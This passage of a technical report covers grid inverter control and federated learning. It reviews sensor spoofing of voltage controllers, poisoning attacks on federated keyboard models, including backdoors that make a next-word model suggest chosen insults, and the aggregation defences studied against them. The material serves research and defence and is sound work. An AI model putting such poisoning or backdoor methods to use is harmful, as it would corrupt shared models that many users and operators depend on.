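The government responded with a retrofit ordinance, the *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), published by the federal justice ministry. Where possible, installers had to set inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Older inverters that could only switch off completely each received one of 16 cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 hertz. These had to be spread evenly over the affected capacity in each control zone. If all 9 gigawatts had used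 this option, each step would have removed about 0.56 gigawatts, well within the reserve. The inverters also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to avoid switching on and off repeatedly.

Changing a number in the software was a large project. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the network technology forum of the German electrical engineering association, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed the retrofit, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Most required a visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems far larger than 100 kilowatts. The study expected the work to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, and excluded rooftop systems of up to 10 kilowatts. In August of that year, pv magazine (2014) reported delays because the work involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

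Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilise the frequency. The old rule would be far more dangerous today because German solar capacity passed 100 gigawatts in 2024, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025).

Every inverter had followed the rule. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, published by DNV, which certifies such equipment, therefore recommends testing the whole system as well as its components. Engineers could find the 50.2 Hz threshold in a document and add up the capacity that would respond to it. A neural network may also change its output sharply at some voltage or frequency, but nobody has written that value down. To find it, an operator would have to run the policy over the full range of readings and check whether many inverters do so at the same value.

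Copies of one policy are especially likely to do so, a risk discussed later in the case of base stations. For *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments in four environments, including the 2021 voltage benchmark. They found that sharing parameters between agents can make them less robust.

### When neighbours confirm each other's false readings

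Droop control and learned control both depend on correct measurements. If a faulty or manipulated sensor reads too low, the inverter supplies reactive power and raises the real voltage. Comparing readings from neighbouring buses can help identify a broken sensor, because it affects the reading at only one bus, while a passing cloud affects the voltage at several. But if several neighbouring readings are false in the same way, they appear to confirm each other.

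*DynaTrust-VVC* (Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a defence against this. They simulated a feeder with 123 buses and ten solar inverters, using minute-by-minute data from real homes. The inverters follow a droop rule with a small correction based on their neighbours. The only learned component is a small neural network in the detector, trained to reproduce normal readings. If the network reproduces a new reading badly, the reading is unusual.

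Each inverter combines this evidence with messages from the three neighbours that affect its voltage most:

alarm score = own evidence × (1 − confirmation by neighbours)

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm at 0.5. For example, suppose an inverter has a false reading with the maximum evidence score of 1. Two of its three neighbours have the same false reading, and the third has a normal one. If all three neighbours count equally, the confirmation is 2/3 and the alarm score is 0.33, which is below the threshold, so the detector treats the event as real.

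DynaTrust-VVC adds a check against the physics of the feeder. From the reported changes in active and reactive power, an inverter calculates how much each neighbour's voltage should have changed. It then assigns the neighbour a level of trust:

trust = exp(−½ × (mismatch / 0.02)²)

When a cloud passes, the change in power explains the change in voltage, so trust stays close to 1. In the simulated attack, three buses suddenly reported voltages 0.035 too low without a matching change in power. If the calculation predicts no change, the mismatch is 0.035 and trust falls to 0.22. In the example, the two neighbours reporting false voltages now count for much less than the one reporting correctly. The confirmation drops to 0.30, the alarm score rises to 0.70, and the detector raises the alarm. Trust falls at once but takes almost six hours to recover half of what it lost, so a neighbour can't regain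 its influence with a few plausible readings.

The detector with the physics check identified the coordinated attack after one minute in all 27 test runs, while the same detector with fixed trust missed it every time. The runs combined nine random seeds with three days of data, so they cover less variety than 27 separate days would. The physics check still worked when the team introduced errors of up to 20% into the inverters' model of the feeder.

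Despite the perfect score, neither version reliably detected false readings that drifted gradually or repeated earlier data, because these readings looked too much like normal variation. The tests used false voltage readings but correct power readings. The method also needs at least one honest neighbour, because it compares the neighbours' trust levels with each other. If trust in all of them fell equally, their messages would count as much as before.

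Detecting the attack also did little to limit its effect. Rafy and colleagues measured how far voltages and reactive power departed from normal operation. Compared with no defence, the full defence reduced this departure by only about 3% in the coordinated attack and increased it by 24% when the false readings repeated earlier data. There was little damage to prevent, since on average 99.6% of buses stayed within the voltage limits without any defence. During a harmless drop in solar output, the detector wrongly flagged about 11% of the readings it checked, roughly the same rate as with fixed trust.

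The physics check is therefore useful to operators as an alarm, but the evidence does not yet justify letting it correct the inverters unsupervised. The later case on water utilities covers physical checks on training data.

### Harm that the reward does not show

An operator who monitors the reward can miss a danger even when all the readings are correct. For example, if all 100 buses on a feeder are at a voltage of 1.02, the average deviation is 0.020. If 90 of them then improve to 1.015 and the other ten rise to 1.06, the average deviation falls to 0.0195. A reward based on that average goes up, although ten buses now exceed the limit.

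A controller can also reduce losses by letting the voltage run too high, which could make it look efficient. Many devices draw less current when the voltage is higher, and less current means less heat in the wires. If every device kept its power constant, raising all voltages by 5% would cut the losses by about 9%.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied this problem in agents that had learned to pursue a reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. In several simulated environments, disturbing some agents' observations raised the safety cost while the reward stayed close to normal, so an operator watching only the reward would have had little reason to intervene.

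They also proved an upper bound on the added safety cost. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance and to the square of the number of compromised agents, though the actual harm may be far smaller. In voltage control, the square can arise when the cost is the square of the voltage's deviation from nominal. If each compromised inverter raises the voltage at a bus by 0.01, three raise it by about 0.03 and add about nine times as much cost as one.

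Several small deviations at once can therefore deserve more attention than one large deviation. An alarm that checks each inverter separately would miss this pattern, so the operator also needs to count how many neighbouring inverters start behaving unusually at about the same time.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) show that reward can also be a misleading measure of an attack's severity. They simulated one learned controller for a whole 123-bus feeder and falsified its voltage readings in two ways. Over 50 simulated days, correct readings led to an average reward of −7.11 and 650 voltage violations. One kind of falsification lowered the reward to −23.34 and caused 3,000 violations, while the other lowered it to −19.96 and caused 5,437. An operator watching only the reward would have noticed both attacks but would have thought the more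 dangerous one was milder.

The operator should therefore record safety data separately, including the highest and lowest voltage at any bus, the number of buses outside the limits and how long they stay there. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a newer set of simulated tasks. In one of them, 12 batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads share a reward for low losses, while the simulator records voltage violations, overloaded lines and infeasible device commands as three separate measures.

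Some of these measurements should come from meters that the controllers do not use. If an inverter's sensor shows 1.02 when the real voltage is 1.06, a safety record based on that sensor will also show 1.02.

### Hard limits and fallback control

Monitoring helps only if something can act on the alarm in time. Training the controllers to withstand disturbances is another option. Chung and Zhang tested two kinds of falsified readings. When training included the more dangerous kind, neither kind caused violations in their tests. But a controller trained on the less dangerous kind still had 257 violations when it met the more dangerous one. Li and colleagues found more generally that agents that withstood one type of disturbance could fail under another. An operator can't train controllers for every fault, so the system also needs protection that doesn't depend on the learned policy.

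A hard limit is a fixed check between the policy and the equipment that can cap an inverter's reactive power and restrict how fast it changes. Wang and colleagues allowed their agents to use only 60% or 80% of the available reactive power, depending on the network. The inverters in the DynaTrust-VVC tests could change their reactive power by at most 5% of their capacity per minute. A rate limit slows the growth of swings like those of the three inverters and gives the operator time to react, but it also slows the response to a real emergency.

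Ten inverters can each stay within their own limit and still raise the voltage too far together, so a safety check needs to consider their combined effect. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) builds a guarantee of safe voltage into a learned controller that adjusts its settings step by step using measured voltages and currents. Its test results on a simulated 20-kilovolt network are encouraging, but false measurements could undermine the protection.

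If the policy keeps hitting the limits or the safety record shows repeated violations, the inverters can switch to fallback control. Droop control suits this role because it needs no central computer or messages from neighbours. In the charging-hub simulation it prevented about as many hours of low voltage as learned control did, so the main drawback of switching may be higher losses.

The fallback has to be stable when every inverter on the feeder uses it, unlike the droop settings in the example with three inverters. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) describes how to choose how strongly each inverter responds so that they are stable together. It uses data from a feeder in Vermont with 1,072 connection points, 30 of them with solar panels. The stability guarantee relies on a simplified linear model, so the operator would still have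 to test the settings in a more detailed simulation and check them again when new inverters join.

When an inverter's own voltage sensor is unreliable, DynaTrust-VVC estimates the voltage from the last trusted value and later changes in power. Droop control is the wrong fallback in this case because it would react to the false reading. If the inverter has too few trusted neighbours to make the estimate, it keeps the last reactive-power setting from before the sensor came under suspicion. A setting from the morning may be wrong by noon, so the operator needs a time limit, after which the inverter could slowly reduce its reactive power to zero.

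The switch to fallback can repeat the 50.2 hertz mistake. If every inverter stops using its learned policy at exactly 1.05, all their outputs change at once, and the voltage may jump past the opposite limit. Different thresholds, random delays and a gradual transition would spread out the change. The return to learned control needs the same precautions, and a waiting period so that the inverters do not switch back and forth.

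False alarms will also trigger the fallback, so it has to be safe enough for regular use. The operator should test it with all the inverters switching together and with only some switching, since a partial failure leaves some inverters under learned control and others under fixed control. *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments* (2026) set up a real-time simulation to study a similar mixture, with two groups of five inverters that can run different fixed rules.

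All of this is much easier to arrange before installation. The German retrofit took years partly because technicians had to visit most of the systems. An inverter with a learned policy should therefore leave the factory with its limits and fallback built in, and with a secure way to change their settings remotely.

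## Phone keyboards: poisoned updates among millions of nodes

Phones that train a common keyboard model affect one another only through that model, unlike inverters on a shared power line. The best-known example is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. Google's white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the keyboard as one of the company's earliest adopters of federated learning.

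The phones train models that suggest the next word, complete a phrase and re-rank candidate words while someone types. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google groups the phones by language and location.

Google also uses two privacy techniques that affect how well the system withstands bad updates. Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can change the model, usually by capping the size of each update and adding random noise to the total. The cap also reduces the damage a bad update can do. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any of them individually, so the server can't identify which update caused the damage.

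### Bad data, bad updates and hidden triggers

Software faults can cause bad updates, and so can attackers, through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data the phone learns from, perhaps with a program that types the same false sentence thousands of times. The phone's training software still works as designed, but it computes an update from bad data. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the phone and replaces the update.

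Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning because the attacker can send updates that no data could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a calculation that returns the larger of two numbers. If one of the numbers rises slightly, the result either rises by the same amount or stays the same, so the gradient is always 1 or 0. No fake typing can make it −20, but an attacker who writes the update directly can send any number.

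Some attackers aim to make the model worse for everybody, which is called an untargeted attack. Even a small loss of accuracy can benefit a competitor, and it is hard to notice. If the attack holds a model at 80% accuracy, its operator may never find out that it could have reached 85%.

A targeted attack, such as a backdoor, causes errors only on inputs the attacker chooses. A poisoned keyboard might work normally except that it suggests an insult after a certain politician's name. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an experiment by Bagdasaryan and others in which a backdoor in a next-word model worked more than 90% of the time.

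### Ten updates and six ways to combine them

Suppose ten phones each send an update for one parameter. Nine are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 9.0. The tenth sends −20. The average is (9.0 − 20)/10, or −1.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction even though nine of the ten updates were positive.

Robust aggregation rules limit this effect in different ways:

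- The **median** sorts the values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. Here both middle values are 1.0.
- The **trimmed mean** discards the same number of values at each end and averages the rest. Without −20 and 1.2, the remaining eight add up to 7.8, and their average is 0.975.
- **Krum** keeps only the update that is closest to its neighbours. With n updates, of which it expects f to be bad, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. With f = 1, each of the updates at 1.0 scores 0.08 and the one at −20 scores over 3,000, so Krum returns 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates and averages them.
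- **Norm bounding** shrinks every update that exceeds a maximum size. With a maximum of 1.2, the −20 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.78.
- **Centred clipping** limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result. If that result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.2, the −20 counts as 0.8 and the average is 0.98.

A real update contains a value for each of perhaps a million parameters. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum and the two clipping rules treat the whole update as one vector and measure its length or its distance from other updates.

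If the tenth phone sends 0.8 instead of −20, its number matches one sent by an honest phone, so no rule can distinguish the two.

| Rule | Result if the tenth phone sends −20 | Result if it sends 0.8 | Bad nodes tolerated among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.975 | 0.975 | 49 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Norm bounding | 0.78 | 0.98 | 49 |
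| Centred clipping | 0.98 | 0.98 | 49 |

The 0.8 does little harm here, but an attacker could shift all million parameters slightly in a harmful direction. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a 2019 attack, called Little Is Enough, that does this while keeping its changes small compared with the differences between honest updates.

The last column of the table follows from the conditions listed for each rule in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). If f of n nodes are bad, Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, and the other robust rules require 2f + 1 < n. Most of the rules also assume that honest nodes have similar data, which is often untrue in infrastructure, as in the case of the water utilities.

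Bad nodes can still influence the result even when the conditions hold. With four phones out of ten at −20, the median would be halfway between the two lowest honest updates. The trimmed mean can withstand only as many bad nodes as it removes at each end, so it would have to discard 98 values to tolerate 49 bad nodes out of 100. Norm bounding has no clear threshold at which it fails. If the honest phones average 1.0, each additional bad phone at −1.2 lowers the average further, from 0.78 with one bad phone in ten to 0.12 with four. Shejwalkar and colleagues list norm bounding's theoretical robustness as "not established".

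Some of the rules also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In a simulation by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 nodes whose data differed, a model for classifying small photographs reached 86.6% accuracy with averaging, norm bounding or the trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median, and only 46.9% with Krum, which keeps only one update per round. Krum also requires more computation because it compares every pair of updates. A round with 5,000 phones has about 12.5 million pairs, whereas norm bounding needs only 5,000 length measurements.

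### The case for simple defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have greatly overestimated the danger to systems like Gboard. In published attacks, researchers often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the nodes. Gboard has about a billion installations, so this would mean up to 250 million phones.

Model poisoning requires control of each phone's software. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with Google's changes to the training software. A team able to do this could earn more from stealing passwords or from ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider 0.01% of phones a realistic upper limit for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which needs less access. Out of a billion phones,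 those limits are 100,000 and one million. Buying 100,000 phones would cost about $2.5 million, which a government or large criminal group could afford.

They tested these shares in simulations with between 1,000 and 34,000 nodes, of which the server selected 25 or 50 per round. Real keyboard data are not public, so they used handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records. The introduction of their paper gives these accuracies for plain averaging, with no defence:

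| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of nodes | Model poisoning, 0.01% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of the nodes were compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm bounding protects as well as the rules that need more computation. They also recommend limiting how much data each node can contribute. Their strongest data poisoning attack on the handwriting model used 20,000 examples per compromised node, while an honest node had only about 20. When each node was limited to 100 times the honest average, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the handwriting and photograph models, even with plain averaging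 and 1% of nodes compromised.

The results for plain averaging are weaker evidence than they appear. The loss from model poisoning on handwriting is ten percentage points in the introduction but about two in the results section. For data poisoning, it is two points in the introduction but about five in the results section. In the photograph test, 0.01% of the 1,000 nodes is a tenth of a node, so that figure can't describe a fixed group of compromised phones.

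The reported accuracy is the highest the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, though, a single poisoned update of unlimited size can ruin the model, and in the handwriting test about two or three of the 500 rounds would have included a compromised node. The reported accuracy may therefore describe the model before the damage, and an operator would get that accuracy only by noticing the damage and restoring an earlier version.

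Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that averaging is resilient because phones are selected at random, so most rounds include no compromised phone. If 0.01% of phones are compromised and each round selects 50, only about 0.5% of rounds include a compromised one. But they add that real systems may select up to 5,000 phones per round, which would raise that share to about 39%. At that scale, some limit on the size of updates is essential.

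The argument for norm bounding is stronger. If 5,000 phones take part and one sends an update of −1.2 while the others average 1.0, the overall average is 0.9996. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which has an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check this arithmetic. The argument applies only to untargeted attacks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors.

### Steady pressure over many rounds

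Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, reply that earlier attacks looked weak because their changes partly cancelled out. An attack might increase a parameter in one round and decrease it in the next. Xie and colleagues measured this in a simulation that trained a handwritten-digit recognition model using the trimmed mean. One known attack reversed more than 35% of its changes from one round to the next throughout training. Another reversed only about 10% during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model had a high error rate. Later it reversed over 40%, and the model recovered.

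Small shifts add up when a phone consistently pushes the average in the same direction. In the worked example, a phone that sends 0.8 lowers the average by 0.02, and sending 1.2 in the next round cancels the effect. If it instead sends a value 0.2 below the honest average in each of 100 rounds, the total shift is 2.0 before the honest phones begin to correct it. None of these updates looks unusual, so a rule that checks one round at a time gives no reason to reject any of them.

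Xie and colleagues built an attack that keeps pushing the model in one direction and requires no knowledge of honest phones' data or of the defence. They report that it defeated eight defences, including the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and norm bounding, on five standard datasets, in many cases leaving a model no better than random guessing. They also designed a detector for nodes whose updates always point the same way, but a slightly less consistent version of the attack evaded it.

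These results don't directly contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because these simulations had far more attackers. The digit test had one fake node for every five genuine ones. At Gboard's scale, that ratio would mean 200 million fake phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues had also tested long attacks, though with older methods and fewer attackers. When 0.1% of nodes poisoned their updates over 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than five percentage points. Testing the consistent attack with 0.1% of nodes for as long would address the disagreement more directly than another test with 20%.

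### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose which attacks to test it on, so results from different papers are hard to compare. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, using two training methods and data that was either similar or different across nodes. All 2,040 combinations were simulated, with every node taking part in every round.

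Some of the simplest attacks were among the strongest. The table gives the model's average accuracy across all defences, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Reversed updates | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Fang (tailored to evade Krum) | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 70.1% |

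Random noise was the most damaging untargeted attack on photographs, even though it needs no knowledge of the other nodes. The Little Is Enough attack was among the strongest on digits but had almost no effect on photographs, because its standard settings made the changes too small. Zhang and colleagues explain that crude attacks still work against defences that check for particular suspicious patterns but lack a robust statistic such as the median. A system that fails against random noise would also be vulnerable to a broken phone, so operators should test against crude faults before sophisticated attacks.

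The next table compares the defences. The last column gives the average success rate of attacks that try to cause an error the attacker has chosen. Most of these attacks plant backdoors.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, digits | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, photographs | Success of targeted attacks, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (no defence) | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
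| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

Norm bounding protected the digit model well against untargeted attacks, which fits the argument for simple defences. But it reduced the success rate of targeted attacks only from 76.7% to 75.6%. A backdoor update can be small enough to stay under the cap. Krum and Multi-Krum blocked many more targeted attacks but did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on the digit model. An operator who chooses a defence by its overall accuracy may therefore leave the system open to backdoors.

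FLTrust did best in all three columns because, unlike the other rules, it uses a small set of clean data kept on the server. The server computes its own update from these data, then gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction and ignores those that point the opposite way. This is difficult for a keyboard because the clean data have to resemble what people really type, which federated learning is meant to avoid collecting.

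### The 2026 results

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each compromised phone works alone, using only its own data and the models it receives from the server, so the attacker doesn't need to coordinate thousands of phones. Malware could in principle spread such an attack without a central computer to direct it. The paper assumes that 20% of nodes are malicious unless it states otherwise, so the attack still requires many infected phones.

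In their simulation with handwritten digits, the model reached about 95% accuracy without an attack. The uncoordinated attack reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points with plain averaging, and by 12 to 15 with the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. Two newer defences did much worse than these older rules, losing 81 points with SignGuard and 79 with FLAME. FLTrust limited the loss to about 7 points. The tests did not include norm bounding on its own, so they don't directly evaluate the main recommendation of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

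Mouri and colleagues also retested the attack by Xie and colleagues and found smaller effects. On digits, it reduced accuracy by 84 points with plain averaging but by no more than 14 with any defence. On photographs, it reduced accuracy by 38 points with the median and 51 with the trimmed mean, but by only 3 with Multi-Krum. The length of training may explain part of the difference. The digit test by Xie and colleagues ran for about 2,500 rounds, whereas one of the new tests, on images of clothing, ran for 250, so the attack's steady effect had less time to accumulate.

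An attacker can also behave well in some rounds to gain trust. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, point out that the share of bad updates then changes from round to round, which defeats defences that always remove a fixed number. They add that methods that always split updates into two groups and discard the smaller one will discard honest updates in rounds without an attack. Their defence groups similar updates, keeps the group that matches a few nodes the server knows to be honest, and tries to recover honest updates that fell just outside that group. They report better results than existing methods on two image datasets and a news-recommendation dataset.

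FLTrust and this defence rely on a trusted reference, either clean data or known honest nodes. A keyboard company could run some phones itself as the honest nodes, but their updates would need to resemble those of real users in each language and region.

### Which assumptions decide the dispute

The share of bad nodes matters most, and it depends on which group of phones is counted. An attacker who controls 100,000 phones out of a billion has 0.01% of them. But Google trains models on groups of phones that share a language and location. If the attacker could place all 100,000 in a group of one million, they would make up 10% of it. A limit that seems safe across all phones may therefore be too optimistic for a language with fewer users.

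The cost of fake accounts determines how easily an attacker can reach such a share. Xie and colleagues assume that a laptop can imitate many phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the company can detect this, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it uses federated learning. They cite a 2019 CNN report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year, which shows that people create fake accounts in enormous numbers but also that a company can remove many of them. A check that each update comes from a genuine phone running unmodified software would stop simple imitations, but not data poisoning, in which the phone and its software are genuine.

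The attacker's phones can act only in the rounds they take part in. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) gives an example with 100 nodes, of which the server selects 10 at random per round. To have a 99% chance of at least four malicious nodes in a round, the attacker would have to control 71 of the 100. Few attacks need four nodes in nearly every round, so most are easier than this figure suggests. With 20 malicious nodes, at least one would take part in about 90% of rounds, and four or more in about 11%. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the honest nodes undo the damage between attacks.

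Fake phones may also be selected more often than real ones, because they can be available all the time. Real phones are available only some of the time, for example while charging. If real phones are available 5% of the time and fake ones always, fake phones that make up 0.1% of the total would make up about 2% of those available. The Gboard team chose a privacy method that doesn't require uniform random selection, because that is hard to ensure in practice. Defences that rely on random selection need evidence about which phones take part.

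### Ten utilities and a billion phones

A federation of ten utilities differs from Gboard in almost all these respects. Each utility takes part in every round, so random selection gives no protection. A single bad utility makes up 10% of the nodes, which is 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning among phones.

They nevertheless regard such federations as safer. The participants are organisations bound by contract, with professional staff maintaining their systems, so an attacker would have to break into a company and stay undetected. In their simulations of data poisoning with 50 organisations, a small share of dishonest customers had no effect on the shared model, even with plain averaging. They did not test an organisation that sends bad updates itself, because they consider this unlikely.

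This argument covers attacks but not faults. A contract doesn't stop a utility from installing faulty software, and with only ten participants, one fault can affect every round. Norm bounding also offers less protection with so few participants. In the worked example, a single bad node reduced the average from 1.0 to 0.78, whereas among 5,000 phones it would barely change the average.

The problem gets worse towards the end of training, when honest updates shrink. If nine utilities send 0.1 and the tenth sends −1.2, the average is −0.03, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though every update is within the limit. Among 5,000 phones, one such update would still leave the average at about 0.0997. A small federation therefore has to lower the limit as training progresses or use a rule such as the median, which is 0.1 here.

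Utilities do have some advantages. The federation knows all its members, so nobody can add thousands of fake ones. If the members agree to let the server see their individual updates, an engineer can ask a member that sends a strange update what has changed in its network. The members could also agree on a small set of shared test data, which would make a method like FLTrust easier to use than it is for phone keyboards. These checks take time and staff, but a federation of ten utilities can do them for every suspicious update, which would be impossible with a billion phones.

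## Water utilities that train a shared detector

A federation of ten water utilities might train a shared program to recognise normal operation and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. The cause could be a burst main, a worn pump or an intruder who has taken control of a valve. Few utilities have enough data to build a good detector alone. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single plant runs within a narrow range of conditions and records few incidents and almost no labelled attacks. Its records are also commercially sensitive and subject to security rules such as the European Union's NIS2 directive, so the utility can't simply send them to the other members.

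Nijsse and colleagues use an autoencoder, which, like the neural network in the inverters' detector, learns to reproduce normal readings. It compresses ten successive readings from every channel into 24 numbers, then reconstructs those readings, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is higher than 99.5% of the errors on clean data.

However, the detector treats anything in its training data as normal. If one utility's data contain an attack, the shared model can learn to reconstruct it, and all ten utilities may then miss that attack when it happens. They may not notice the missed alarm until a tank overflows, whereas a keyboard user sees a bad suggestion at once.

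### How a filter discards an honest plant

Robust aggregation works best when honest updates are similar, but updates from water plants vary with their equipment, settings and daily demand patterns. An update from a plant that has recorded a rare fault differs even more from the rest.

Suppose only one of the ten utilities has a reverse-osmosis stage, which forces water through a membrane at high pressure, and one model parameter matters only for that stage. The other nine plants' updates for this parameter are noise: −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The tenth plant computes an update of 1.0 from its data and sends it.

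The average of the ten updates is 0.10, but the median is 0. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is 0.0025, and Krum would probably select the whole update from one of the other nine plants. With averaging, the parameter closes a tenth of the remaining gap each round and 90% of the original gap in 22 rounds, but with the median it stays at about zero however long training lasts. The detector may then give constant false alarms at the tenth plant. If the operator raises the alarm threshold to stop them, the detector may miss real faults there.

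*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed the same effect with handwritten digits. In one test, 20 honest nodes held different data and some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 nodes copied the updates of one honest node, which made that node's data seem more typical than they were.

| Rule | All honest, similar data | All honest, different data | Five copying nodes, different data |
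|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When participants held different data, models trained with the median or Krum learned little beyond the two or three most common digits, even without an attacker. In a water detector, the equivalent would be failing to learn rare faults. The copying attack is hard to filter out because each copy is identical to a genuine update.

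As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates before applying the robust rule. Averaging in pairs raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% in the test without attackers. But *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences between updates in every round and may increase the share of bad inputs. For example, if three of ten utilities send bad updates and each lands in a different pair, three of the five averages are bad, which is a majority.

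### Why more data does not remove the error

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a limit that no aggregation rule can overcome when the server doesn't know which nodes are honest. In the worst case,

squared gradient at the final model ≥ constant × δ × ζ²

The gradient measures how steeply the honest nodes' average error changes with the parameters. It is zero at the best model, so a positive lower bound means that training isn't guaranteed to reach that model. δ is the fraction of nodes that may be bad. ζ², the measure of heterogeneity, is an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest nodes' gradients and their mean.

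The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same updates. Suppose the updates from nine of ten plants indicate that the best value for a shared parameter is 0, and the tenth plant's updates indicate 10. If all ten plants are honest, the best shared value is the average of the ten values, 1. If the tenth is an attacker pretending to have unusual equipment, the best value is 0. Because the updates are the same, the server has to choose the same value in both cases. The value with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 either way.

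With a simple squared-error measure, the gradient at that point is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. When all ten plants are honest, nine have gradients that differ from the mean by 1 and the tenth has one that differs by 9, so the heterogeneity ζ² is (9 × 1 + 81)/10, or 9. One node in ten may be bad, so δ is 0.1 and δζ² is 0.9. The proof multiplies this by a quarter, which gives a floor of 0.225, just below the 0.25 in the example.

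Neither more data nor more rounds of training would show whether the tenth plant's update can be trusted. More data would let each plant measure its own best value more exactly, but the values would still be 0 and 10. The server needs evidence from outside the updates, such as an engineer's confirmation that the plant has the equipment.

Utilities can also use the formula to decide whether to split a federation into groups of similar plants. In a group of five, one bad plant makes up 20% of the nodes instead of 10%, so the split lowers the floor only if it reduces ζ² by more than half.

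The error floor can disappear if the model has enough parameters to fit every honest plant at once. The honest plants' gradients then all approach zero at the same point, so a bad update stands out more as training progresses. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model in this case, but only if the share of bad nodes is small enough given how much the honest nodes differ.

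*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) makes this condition more precise. A fixed limit on the differences, such as ζ², does not hold even for some simple regression problems, so the paper lets the differences grow with the average gradient at a rate B. The share of bad nodes must then be below 1/(2 + B²), rather than the usual one half. For the reverse-osmosis parameter, if nine of the ten plants are honest and one of those nine has the equipment, B² is 8 and the share must be below one in ten. Even one bad node is therefore too many, because the server can't distinguish an honest plant reporting unusual equipment from a bad one doing the same.

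### Wrong labels and drifting sensors

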